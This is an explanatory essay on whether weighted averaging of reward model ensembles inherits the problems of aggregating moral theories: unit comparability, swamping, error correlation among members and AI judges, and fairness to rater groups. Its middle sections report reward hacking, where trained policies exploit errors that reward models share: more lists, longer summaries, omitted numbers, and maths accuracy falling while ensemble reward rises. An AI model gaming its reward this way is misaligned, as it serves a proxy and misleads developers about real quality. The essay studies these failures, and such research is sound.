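# Do reward model ensembles inherit the problems of aggregating moral theories?

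## Reward models, ensembles and moral uncertainty

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. AI developers train it on judgments, from people or from other AI systems, about which responses are better, and then use it to train a language model to produce responses that score highly. Often they use several reward models, together called an ensemble, and combine the scores. Its members disagree, sometimes sharply, so whoever builds an ensemble needs a rule for turning several scores into one.

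Moral philosophers work on a problem of the same form. Someone may find several conflicting moral theories plausible, have no prospect of settling which is right, and still have to act. Philosophers have proposed rules for this situation, mostly since 2000, and critics have described the faults of these rules in some detail. The most prominent rule is a weighted sum, which is also the simplest way to combine reward models. This raises the questions of which faults also arise in AI training and whether some designs avoid them.

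### Fitting a reward model

Reward models for language models became widely known through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was central to the success of the first ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as now only one part of the training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. Much of the training for reasoning uses reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, while RLHF is used for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify. Those are presumably also the matters on which raters disagree for reasons other than carelessness.

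In the standard set-up a rater sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Picking is much easier than writing a good response, but a pile of choices is not yet a score. The Bradley–Terry model supplies the link. It assumes that every response has a score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring response a to response b is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

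P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap enters the formula, so a single score such as 4.2 has no meaning by itself, and adding 10 to every score doesn't change the predictions.

The reward model is usually a language model to which developers attach a small extra layer that outputs a single number. For each comparison in the data, they compute the loss

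−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

and adjust the model to make the average loss smaller. If the chosen response already scores 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores 2 points below, the loss is about 2.13, and the correction is correspondingly stronger. The aim is a model that also scores responses no rater has seen.

### Training against the scores

In this literature a policy is a language model regarded as a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x. Developers start from a base policy, π_base, and look for the policy that maximizes

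E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_base).

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_base(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they separate, and β sets the penalty per unit of divergence. Developers include the penalty because a reward model is an imperfect stand-in for what people want. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes how, when training goes too far, the reward model's score usually keeps rising while quality by the true standard improves for a time and then declines.

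The maximization has an exact solution. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into a minimization of the average of log(π/π_base) − r/β. Apart from a term that does not depend on π, that average is the KL divergence between π and a distribution proportional to π_base · exp(r/β). A KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only where the two distributions coincide. Hence the best policy is

π_opt(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

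with Z(x) as the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

If two responses start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other when β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β = 0.1. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that errors that look minor in the reward model can become large ones in the policy when the penalty is weak. Practical training algorithms only approximate this optimum, but the size of the gap between two scores still matters, as well as which score is higher.

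Best-of-n selection is simpler and leaves the language model unchanged. For each prompt, the developer draws n responses and returns the one with the highest score. The KL divergence from the base policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows slowly. It is about 1.8 for 16 samples and about 8.4 for 12,500, the most that Coste and colleagues drew. Best-of-n uses only the order of the final scores. But an ensemble's final score combines its members' scores, so the size of the gaps between each member's scores helps determine that order.

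### Ensembles and pooled reward models

The word "ensemble" covers designs with quite different purposes. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with the same settings, varying only the random seed, which affects the starting values of the added output layer and the order of the training examples. They wanted to protect against a single faulty model. If five models trained this similarly give a response very different scores, a high score from one of them is suspect. They tried combining the scores by taking the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

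Researchers still use this kind of averaging with newer scorers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses an ensemble of AI judges that rate responses on a short numerical scale, and its baseline training reward is the mean of their ratings. Averaging is meant to cancel out the quirks of individual judges. A refinement gives more weight to more confident judges, measuring confidence from the probabilities each judge assigns to the possible ratings.

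Ensemble members can also represent different people. The pipeline in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) begins with a single Bradley–Terry fit to comparisons from many annotators, which learns a few basic reward functions and the proportions in which to mix them for each annotator. This gives every annotator a personal reward function, and later stages assemble a jury from these functions. A coarser version has one member for each group of raters, such as one per country or profession. Disagreement in such an ensemble need not mean that any member is defective, since the people they represent may want different things.

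Developers usually fit a single reward model, rather than an ensemble, to the pooled judgments of all the raters. Halpern and colleagues argue that this hides the question of how to combine conflicting views but doesn't avoid it, because the fitting has to reconcile the raters somehow (under idealized conditions, the model ranks responses as the Borda rule, an old voting method, would). A single reward model also isn't neutral between groups. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compares the scores that reward models give to possible answers in an opinion survey with the answers people gave. Some demographic groups are better represented than others, and the ranking of the groups is much the same across reward models.

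When an ensemble has separate members, the developer has to choose their weights openly. The weight c_i is the share of influence that member i is meant to have, and the weights sum to 1. The right weights depend on why the developer consults raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) considers a majority and a minority of annotators with very different preferences. If annotators merely extend the designers' judgment, there is little reason to adjust for group membership. There may be a reason if annotators supply evidence about some further question, or if they have their own authority over how the system behaves.

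### Acting under moral uncertainty

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) opens with a woman who could spend £20 on a meal out or on bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts about what the money would do. Her uncertainty is moral, because she does not know how strong her duties to distant strangers are, and so whether she is obliged to give the money away.

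In their framework, a decision-maker faces a set of options and has a credence in each of several moral theories, i.e., a probability that the theory is correct. Each theory assigns every option a degree of choice-worthiness, which is the strength of the reasons for choosing it according to that theory. Some theories only rank the options, but the ones that matter most here also compare the gaps between them, so that option A may beat B by twice as much as B beats C. These theories' choice-worthiness numbers form an interval scale, like temperatures in Celsius, so multiplying them all by a positive constant or adding a constant to them all represents the same theory equally well.

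An obvious rule, which philosophers call My Favorite Theory, is to follow the theory in which one has the most credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates the rule's weakness with an act that would bring one human a very slight benefit but cause massive harm to some animals. If an agent has 49% credence that the animals have moral standing, My Favorite Theory implies that the agent should perform the act, which seems reckless.

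The main rival is to maximize expected choice-worthiness (MEC). The agent multiplies an option's choice-worthiness on each theory, CW_i, by the credence c_i in that theory, adds up the products, and chooses the option with the highest total:

EC(A) = c_1 · CW_1(A) + c_2 · CW_2(A) + … + c_n · CW_n(A).

With some invented numbers the case of the animals looks like this:

| Option | Theory 1: no moral standing (credence 0.51) | Theory 2: moral standing (credence 0.49) | Expected choice-worthiness |
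|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | −100 | 0.51 − 49 = −48.49 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under MEC the agent should refrain, even though the theory that favours acting is more probable. The less probable theory has larger stakes, meaning larger gaps between its values for the options, and most people would want the stakes to count in this case.

MacAskill and colleagues defend MEC by analogy with uncertainty about facts, for which maximizing expected value is the orthodox rule. They argue that the analogy holds even though moral truths, if there are any, are necessary truths. The thousandth digit of π is also a matter of necessity, but someone who has not worked it out should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the digit is 7. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and others hold that what a person ought to do depends on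 the true moral principles and not on that person's credences about them, in which case there is no relevant expected value to maximize.

The table also shows a second difficulty. On an interval scale, multiplying both of Theory 1's numbers by 1,000 changes nothing about the theory, which still favours acting over refraining and has no other gap to compare with that one. But the expected choice-worthiness of acting becomes 510 − 49 = 461, so the agent should now act. (The verdict changes once the multiplier exceeds about 96.) Applying MEC therefore requires an intertheoretic comparison, which compares the size of a value difference on one theory with its size on another. MacAskill and colleagues accordingly recommend plain MEC only where such comparisons are available, and propose substitutes for the remaining cases.

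### From theories to members

Replace the theories with reward models and the sum stays as it was. For a prompt x and a response y, the weighted ensemble score is

R(x, y) = c_1 · r_1(x, y) + c_2 · r_2(x, y) + … + c_n · r_n(x, y),

and the plain average of five members is the case in which every c_i equals one fifth. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, made the link explicit. They treated the choice-worthiness function of each theory as a reward function and trained agents on small simulated trolley problems, the philosophers' dilemmas in which saving several people means killing one. MEC then amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning on the credence-weighted sum. They also saw the trouble with units at once: if one theory's rewards come in "utils" and another's in "micro-utils", the latter receives undue weight.

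| Moral uncertainty | Reward model ensemble |
|---|---|
| Theory | Member |
| Credence | Weight, c_i |
| Choice-worthiness | Score |
| Option | Response |
| Decision | Prompt |

In the second row, a credence is a probability of being correct, but a weight need not be. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, interpret credences as the proportions of people who endorse each theory. This suits an ensemble with one member per group of raters. It suits five copies with different seeds less well, because the copies differ by chance and don't represent different views. Szabo and Modgil also let credences vary with the situation. In their example, a firefighting robot with little time and computing power should put less credence in a utilitarian evaluation that depends on a long-range forecast it cannot make reliably. The confidence weighting in *Judging the Judges* is similar, and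 a fixed weight for each member is the simple case.

Four problems from the philosophical literature might carry over to reward model ensembles, following the correspondences in the table. First, theories may have no common unit of value, so there is no fact about whether a gap of 1 on one scale is larger or smaller than a gap of 1 on another. The second problem is swamping, in which a theory with larger stakes decides most choices even though other theories have as much credence or more. The third is fanaticism, the extreme case of swamping, in which a theory with a tiny credence decides choices because its stakes are enormous. The fourth comes from normalization, which rescales every theory's values to the same range or variance before adding them. Normalization makes the result depend on which options and decisions are included in the calculation, and it can lead to a series of choices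 that every theory ranks below another available series.

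## Disagreement from error and disagreement about values

Comparing ensemble members to moral theories does not explain why the members disagree, and the case for averaging their scores depends on the reason. Suppose five reward models score two responses to the same prompt. Three score response a 1 point higher than response b, and two score response b 1 point higher, so response a is 0.2 points higher on average.

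If the five members learned from the same data and differ only in their random seeds, they are five estimates of one quantity, how good the raters would find each response. The split is then weak evidence that a is better, and more members would strengthen or correct that evidence. Suppose instead that each member perfectly represents a different fifth of the raters, so that three fifths of the raters want a and two fifths want b. More members would then only measure this split more finely. They would not establish which response is better unless someone first decides that "better" means "better on average across raters", and a rater in the minority may reasonably object to that definition.

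### Averaging as a remedy for error

The true reward, r*, is the score that a perfect model of the raters would give. Each ensemble member's score is r* plus an error. If the errors are independent, average zero and have the same variance σ², the mean of n members' scores has an error variance of σ²/n, so averaging five members cuts the variance to a fifth.

A theorem from December 2026 extends this from the scores to the policy. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, treat the members as independent draws from some distribution of reward models, such as repeated training runs. Let r̄ be the expected score over that distribution and R_n the mean of n members. The proof has two steps. For any two reward models r and s with bounded scores, the policies that are optimal under the KL penalty differ in expected true reward by at most

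C · sd(r*) · ‖r − s‖,

where sd(r*) is the standard deviation of the true reward and ‖r − s‖ is the root-mean-square difference between the two models' scores, both taken over the base policy's responses. And the mean of n independent draws typically lies within a distance of r̄ that shrinks as 1/√n. So the expected true reward of the ensemble's policy approaches that of the policy optimal for r̄, at the same rate. If the members are unbiased, meaning that r̄ = r*, the ensemble does as well in the limit as training on the true reward itself.

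A developer can't use this bound to determine how many members are enough. Halving it takes four times as many members, and the constant C depends heavily on the KL penalty β. In the worst case, C is exp(2M/β)/β, where M is the largest absolute score. With M = 1, C is about 7.4 when β = 1 and almost 5 billion when β = 0.1. Real gaps may be far smaller, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test the result on actual ensembles. The condition that the members be unbiased matters more. If they share a bias, r̄ differs from r*, and a larger ensemble converges just as reliably on the policy that is optimal for the biased score.

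### Errors that members share

Correlation between errors puts a floor under what averaging can do. If the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ, the error variance of the mean is

σ² · (1/n + ((n − 1)/n) · ρ),

a standard formula that Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, apply to reward models and AI judges. With ρ = 0.4, five members leave 52% of a single member's error variance instead of 20%, and no number of members brings it below 40%.

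Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) provide the main early evidence on how far reward models share errors in *Helping or Herding?* They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model with five more seeds, producing 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that stay true to their source. The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out data of the kind they were trained on. On the Reddit task, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet on the Reddit and assistant tasks, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different best responses from the same 16 candidates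 more than half the time.

This design separates two kinds of five-member ensemble. Members of a fine-tuning ensemble share a pretrained model, as those of Coste and colleagues did, while members of a pretraining ensemble do not. Eisenstein and colleagues used each kind to select among candidate summaries and had a larger reward model compare the selected summaries with the starting policy's. With the largest members and plain averaging, the results on the Reddit task were:

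| Reward used for selection | Win rate against the starting policy |
|---|---|
| Single reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Fine-tuning ensemble | 87.3% |
| Pretraining ensemble | 90% |

More varied ensemble members therefore help, but the gain is modest. The larger reward model also learned from the same preference data as the members, so it may share some of their errors.

Reinforcement learning exposed errors that even the pretraining ensembles did not remove. On the assistant task, about 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists, compared with about half of the policy's responses after training against the ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length, while summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary that asserts less is harder to fault. All the ensemble members rewarded these patterns, so averaging their scores did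 not remove the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the policy's outputs far from the preference data, where all the members make the same extrapolation errors.

Nor does disagreement between members give a warning. Split each member's error into a part c that all members share and a part u_i of its own, all independent of one another. The mean error then has variance Var(c) + Var(u)/n, while the expected disagreement among the members is ((n − 1)/n) · Var(u), in which c does not appear. Afrin and Shihab also prove a more general point. Take any set of scores, add some amount h(x, y) to the true quality of each response and subtract the same amount from every member's error. The scores stay exactly as they were. Nobody can therefore detect a shared error from the members' scores alone, without outside evidence about quality or further assumptions. (Scoring rules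 that penalize disagreement, the subject of a later section, have the same blind spot.)

AI judges now often stand in for reward models, and more recent work has measured how much their errors overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine judges from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another, and counted the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct. He converted the average correlation between the judges' errors, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). On the main dataset ρ was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. More sophisticated weighting of the judges closed at most 11% of the gap in accuracy between them and independent judges, even when the weighting method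 had access to the right answers.

Better judges may even share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten judges built from five small open-weight models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. On 400 comparisons, three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker judges to a group of six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three leading models alone reached 93.3%. Independence therefore helps, but a developer can give up too much accuracy to get it.

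Those experiments counted votes and did not train a policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained one on school mathematics problems, which have right answers. The reward was the average judgment of four different language models on each solution. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising.

### Dropping the cases of disagreement

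*Judging the Judges* (October 2026) uses disagreement differently. It found that the plain average of two AI judges was a poor training signal. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, policies trained against each judge separately scored 0.296 and 0.338, and the policy trained against their average scored 0.307. The paper's remedy, RaRE (Rubrics as Rewards with Ensembles), removes a response from the training update when the judges' ratings differ by more than a threshold. It replaces the response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt, so that the response doesn't push the policy in either direction.

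With a threshold of 1.2 points on a five-point scale, the filter removed about 5% of responses and raised the score from 0.307 to 0.347. Combining it with confidence weighting on another pair of judges gave 0.364, against 0.339 for the best single judge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the gain over the best single judge (0.412 against 0.406) was not statistically significant. The medical result is more convincing but appears sensitive to tuning. On a smaller set of prompts, a threshold of 1.2 scored 0.330, against 0.314 with no filter, while thresholds of 1.0 and 1.4 both did worse than no filter. That pattern would be unlikely if filtering had a smooth effect, so some of the gain may be due to chance in individual training runs.

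Dropping such cases makes sense if wide disagreement between judges signals that at least one is mistaken and nobody knows which. Even then, as *Judging the Judges* warns, the filter may discard a response on which one judge rightly noticed a danger the other missed. If the two judges stood for two groups of people, the filter would remove the cases in which the groups want different things. The policy would learn only from what they agree on, and its behaviour on contested matters would depend on the base policy and on whatever carries over from the uncontested cases. That might be a defensible compromise, but it would be a side effect of the filtering rather than a deliberate choice.

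### Averaging people who want different things

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, gives a simple example of a conflict of values. If 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful qualifications, a policy trained on the combined preferences will favour directness. The 40% then repeatedly get the style they dislike, although they have made no mistake for the majority to correct. She cites Arrow's theorem, which shows that no rule for combining individual rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, but concedes that it does not formally apply to reward models, which use numerical scores. She concludes only that no way of combining people's preferences is neutral between values.

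The convergence theorem doesn't help here. If each member perfectly represents a randomly chosen rater, the mean of many members approaches the population's average score, and the policy's performance converges accordingly. But the members are unbiased only if r* is that average, and r* is that average only if someone has already chosen to serve the average rater.

There is a utilitarian argument for that choice. If a single response has to serve everyone, and the scores measure how much each person gains or loses, maximizing the average does the most good overall. This argument needs scores that are comparable between people, and it permits large sacrifices by a few for small benefits to many. Gârbacea would rather avoid the choice by giving each user a personalized model within universal safety limits. This seems right to me for a matter such as tone, because readers who prefer one style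 lose nothing when others get a different one. But people disagree about the safety limits too, and those still need a common answer.

Measurements of AI judges also depend on whether annotators' disagreement counts as error. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% a second and 10% a third, scoring against the majority label treats a judge that picks the second label as wrong. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, instead compared judges with the full distribution of human labels. On three datasets, 32 judges together reproduced that distribution about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human labels per item would. Replacing at most two of the most accurate judges in a small panel with individually weaker ones made the panel more diverse and slightly more accurate. A large panel of AI judges is thus a poor substitute for a varied group of people, because the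 judges also share errors about how people disagree.

In practice the line between error and values is blurred. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Two of the models came from one developer, who had trained them on the same preference data but started one from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of models on about 77,000 comparisons. The models in each pair differed in how they scored words for relationships relative to words for individual achievement, and this gap narrowed early in training and then persisted. With 100,000 or more comparisons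 it shrank much further between Llama and Gemma, but reward models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both.

These members differ because of how developers built them, which suggests error. But the differences are systematic and concern what is worth valuing. The data may not show which member is mistaken, since the raters may never have compared love with freedom. Mixing base models is an obvious way to make errors less alike, but it can also introduce conflicts of value that no rater expressed. Members fitted to different groups of raters also contain ordinary errors. A developer can partly separate errors from differences in values by training several members per group with different seeds. Differences within a group then reflect error, while differences between groups reflect values plus any errors specific to one group's members.

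### Belief and representation

A credence is a degree of belief, so it should change with evidence. Someone with 30% credence in a moral theory should lower that credence after finding a strong objection to the theory. A strong objection to views held by 30% of raters, however, does not show that fewer people hold them. If a developer weights those views to reflect the raters' claim to be heard, the objection alone is no reason to reduce the weight. For copies of a reward model that differ only by random seed, a weight is closer to a credence, because it should depend on how accurate the developer expects each copy to be.

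Philosophers sometimes treat credences like population shares. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it. The delegates are a device for reaching a decision, and nobody suffers if one theory's delegates lose every vote. Someone who always acts on a theory in which they have 60% credence may be reckless, or may act wrongly if the other theory is true, but it is hard to see how they could be unfair to the other theory. If 40% of annotators lose on every prompt, however, they are real people who can complain of unfair treatment.

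Still, proportional influence has some appeal even when ensemble members don't represent people. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant describe splitting one's donations among charities in proportion to one's credence in the theories that recommend them. They call this intuitively attractive and observe that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in something like this way. The appeal may come from hedging or from concern for the charities' beneficiaries, and neither reason assumes that a theory can be wronged. When members do represent people, fairness is another reason to object to one member dominating.

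### Counting members

An equal-weight average depends on what counts as one member. Suppose member A scores response a above response b by 1, and member B scores b above a by 1.5. Their average favours b by 0.25. If the developer adds a near-copy of A, the average favours a by about 0.17. The ensemble contains no new view, but A's view now has two thirds of the weight instead of half.

Moral philosophers know a related problem as the individuation of theories. Suppose that someone has 10% credence in utilitarianism and 90% in prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Prioritarians can disagree about how much more. If the 90% is spread evenly over ten versions, each has 9%, and My Favorite Theory tells the person to follow utilitarianism, even where all ten versions advise against it. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*,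 discusses an objection of this form, due to MacAskill. He suggests counting two theories as one only if the person is certain never to face a choice on which they give different advice. To the complaint that the ten versions obviously belong together, he replies that in that case there is a non-arbitrary way of grouping theories, and the rule can use it. (He rejects the rule for other reasons.)

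MEC avoids this difficulty because dividing a theory into versions also divides its credence. If the versions assign the same choice-worthiness, the weighted sum stays the same. In an equal-weight average, however, every added member reduces the influence of all the others. The remedy is to fix the weight of each view first, then divide it among the members that express it. Gustafsson's test is too strict for identifying those members, since even two reward models that differ only by seed will sometimes give the highest score to different responses.

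If the members differ by error, their error correlations are a better guide to weighting them. Afrin and Shihab note that the weights that minimize the variance of the combined error can be calculated from the inverse of the members' error covariance matrix. For three equally noisy members, two with an error correlation of 0.99 and one independent of both, the weights are about 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, so the two near-copies together get about as much weight as the independent member. Estimating the matrix again requires outside evidence of quality. Members that differ only in their training seed are rarely that closely correlated. Hossain and colleagues found error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two such judges, but adding the second judge to the panel increased its effective size by only 0.11 judges.

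The same discount would be a mistake for members that represent people. If two groups have identical opinions, that is no reason to count each of them for half. A member's weight should depend on how many people it represents. If every country has one equally weighted member, each person in a small country has far more influence than each person in a large one. Splitting the large country into regions, each with its own member, would raise its inhabitants' influence without changing anyone's opinion.

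## Whether scores from different members share a unit

How much each member counts depends on the scale of its scores as well as its weight. Each weight multiplies a score, so doubling all of one member's scores has the same effect on the sum as doubling its weight. The weights do what the developer intends only if a difference of 1 represents the same amount on every member's scale. Many philosophers doubt that moral theories meet this condition. Reward models come closer, though perhaps not in the way a developer would want.

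### A scale without a fixed unit

In the usual construction, a theory's choice-worthiness numbers come from its ranking of gambles. If the theory ranks getting B for certain equal to a 50/50 chance of A or C, then B's number is halfway between the numbers for A and C. Gambles at other odds determine the numbers for the other options. But multiplying every number by ten leaves the ranking unchanged. MacAskill and colleagues call the resulting objection the arbitrary unit argument: if a theory is only its ranking, it is meaningless to ask whether its unit is larger than another theory's. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* likens averaging across theories to averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius.

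The difficulty arises even between similar theories. Total utilitarianism values a population by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism divides that sum by the number of people. Brian Hedden's example, which MacAskill and colleagues quote, is a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If everyone now has a wellbeing of 1, the total rises from 6 to 12 billion while the average falls from 1 to 0.5. If these numbers are used without rescaling, MEC favours the policy unless the agent is more than 99.99999999% confident in average utilitarianism.

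Nothing forces anyone to equate one unit of average wellbeing with one unit of total wellbeing, however. An alternative is to give a small benefit to one person the same value on both theories. On average utilitarianism such a benefit counts for less the more people there are, so the exchange rate depends on the population at which one makes the match:

| How the units are matched | Confidence in average utilitarianism above which MEC rejects the policy |
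|---|---|
| One unit of average equals one unit of total | 99.99999999% |
| Equal value of a benefit to one person among 6 billion | 67% |
| Equal value of a benefit to one person among 24 billion | 33% |

MacAskill and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could pick the population size in a non-arbitrary way.

### Sceptics and replies

When theories are further apart, even candidates for the exchange rate are hard to find. In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Tarsney imagines an agent undecided between utilitarianism, on which she should kill one person to save five, and an absolute prohibition on killing. She might be told to kill only if doing so would save at least seven people, but it is hard to see what could make seven the right threshold rather than six or twelve.

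Sceptics argue that nothing could give different moral theories a common unit. In *On the noncomparability of judgments made by different ethical theories*, Gracely (1996) argued that ethical frameworks differ so fundamentally that comparing their degrees of support for an action is "intrinsically invalid", and that one should act on the most defensible framework. Hudson had also rejected such comparisons, and John Broome thinks they are almost always impossible.

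MacAskill and colleagues reply that some comparisons are easy. Two versions of utilitarianism might differ only in whether animals count. They would agree about everything that affects only humans, so it is natural to say that saving a human life matters equally on both. People also make such comparisons in ordinary talk, as when they say that James thinks extramarital sex a minor wrong and Jane thinks it an abomination. A sceptic can say that this compares only ranks, with the act standing higher on James's list than on Jane's. But then it would be a mystery why hedging ever seems sensible, since nobody could tell from ranks alone that a small chance of a grave wrong outweighs a likely small benefit. Tarsney concludes only that the incomparability of some theories would be no reason to give up hedging between the others.

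If some comparisons hold, something should explain them. Structural accounts appeal only to the shape of a theory's numbers, such as their range or their variance (the basis of variance normalization). They always deliver an answer, but it can be a strange one. In the following example from MacAskill and colleagues, an animal life has half the value of a human life:

| Option | Only humans count | Animals count too | Animals count too, after matching the ranges |
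|---|---|---|---|
| No humans, no animals | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 humans | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 100 humans, 800 animals | 100 | 500 | 100 |

Someone who came to believe that animals matter would therefore have to believe that humans matter a fifth as much as she had thought.

Structural accounts also rule out what MacAskill and colleagues call amplified theories, which agree with another theory on every ranking and every ratio of gaps but have larger stakes throughout. Their example is Sophie, who at first thinks that her relationships give the welfare of her family and friends extra value, then decides that everyone's welfare counts equally. She may have concluded that relationships add nothing, so that her family matters less than she had believed, or that she stands in such a relationship to everybody, so that strangers matter more. The two views differ only in that the second has larger stakes,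 so a structural account has to treat them as one. Yet under MEC, Sophie would act as a utilitarian more often if she gave 20% credence to the second view and 80% to some non-consequentialist theory than if she gave the 20% to the first.

Common-ground accounts instead rely on content that theories share. In Tarsney's example, Clara is sure that pleasure has value but unsure whether beauty does. She has credence p in a theory that values only pleasure, and 1 − p in a theory that values both and sets an exchange rate between them. Since she has no doubts about pleasure, she can use it as the unit for both theories. The expected value of an option is then its pleasure plus (1 − p) times its beauty, where one unit of beauty is the amount that the second theory values as much as one unit of pleasure.

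The agreement has to be about value, not just numbers. Andrew Sepielli once proposed equating two theories' gaps in value wherever the theories agree on the ratio of those gaps. For instance, utilitarianism and prioritarianism agree that saving two people of the same age is twice as good as saving one. Suppose each person saved would live nine more years, and the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. Saving one 16-year-old is then worth 9 units under utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 under prioritarianism. Saving one 64-year-old is worth 9 and √73 − √64, or about 0.54. One prioritarian unit therefore equals 9 utilitarian units by the first comparison and about 16.5 by the second. Sepielli has since dropped the proposal.

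MacAskill and colleagues defend a universal scale of choice-worthiness. They suggest that a world where everything had twice its actual mass would differ from ours, even though every ratio of masses would be the same. If choice-worthiness is also a real quantity that options have, then amplifying a theory, by multiplying all its values by the same factor, produces a distinct theory, and the agent can spread her credence over these versions. This explains how comparisons between theories could be true, but it helps less in finding out which ones are. For that, MacAskill and colleagues rely on intuitions about cases and on general theoretical arguments.

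Beliefs about the ratio between units are not enough either. Suppose an agent thinks theory 2's unit is equally likely to be worth ten of theory 1's units or a tenth of one. If she holds theory 1's unit fixed, the expected worth of theory 2's unit is (10 + 0.1)/2 = 5.05 of theory 1's units, but if she holds theory 2's unit fixed, the expected worth of theory 1's unit is 5.05 of theory 2's. The expected choice-worthiness of an option therefore depends on which unit she holds fixed, unless she also has beliefs about the units' absolute sizes, and it is not obvious where she would get these.

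### What Bradley–Terry training measures

Reward models look better off at first. Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the score gap gives

r(a) − r(b) = log(P / (1 − P)),

where P is the chance that a rater prefers a to b. The gap is the log-odds of the choice. The unit is therefore not arbitrary: a gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1. If a developer doubles all the scores of a well-fitted model, its predictions become overconfident and its loss goes up. Members that developers train in this way do share a unit, and adding their scores isn't like adding inches to degrees.

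But the unit measures how consistently raters choose, which need not track how much they care. Write u_i(a) − u_i(b) for how much more rater i cares to get a than b, and suppose that the rater picks a with probability

σ(η_i · (u_i(a) − u_i(b))),

where η_i is the rater's consistency per unit of concern. Training then recovers only the product of η_i and the gap in concern. A rater who cares twice as much and is half as consistent leaves exactly the same data. This is the counterpart of an amplified theory, and no number of comparisons of this kind will reveal it.

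How consistently people choose between responses may not reflect how much they care about the choice. Nearly everyone prefers a response without a spelling mistake, but few would mind much if they got one with a mistake. Someone who finds a question about the end of life very important may still judge similar pairs of answers differently from one day to the next, because the question is hard. Tired or hurried raters are also less consistent about everything.

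The choice of unit can decide which response wins. Suppose an ensemble has one member for each of two groups:

| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Judgments | Prefers A in 73% | Prefers B in 99% |
| Score gap | 1.0 for A | 4.6 for B |
| Weight × gap | 0.80 for A | 0.92 for B |

The weighted mean favours B, but a pooled reward model, trained on comparisons from the two groups in proportion to their weights, would favour A because A wins 0.8 × 73% + 0.2 × 1% = 58.6% of all comparisons.

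If both groups are equally consistent per unit of concern, the smaller group cares 4.6 times as much, and a utilitarian should agree with the weighted mean. The same comparisons would result if the smaller group were twice as consistent per unit of concern, but then its contribution would shrink to 0.46 on the larger group's scale, and the utilitarian should choose A.

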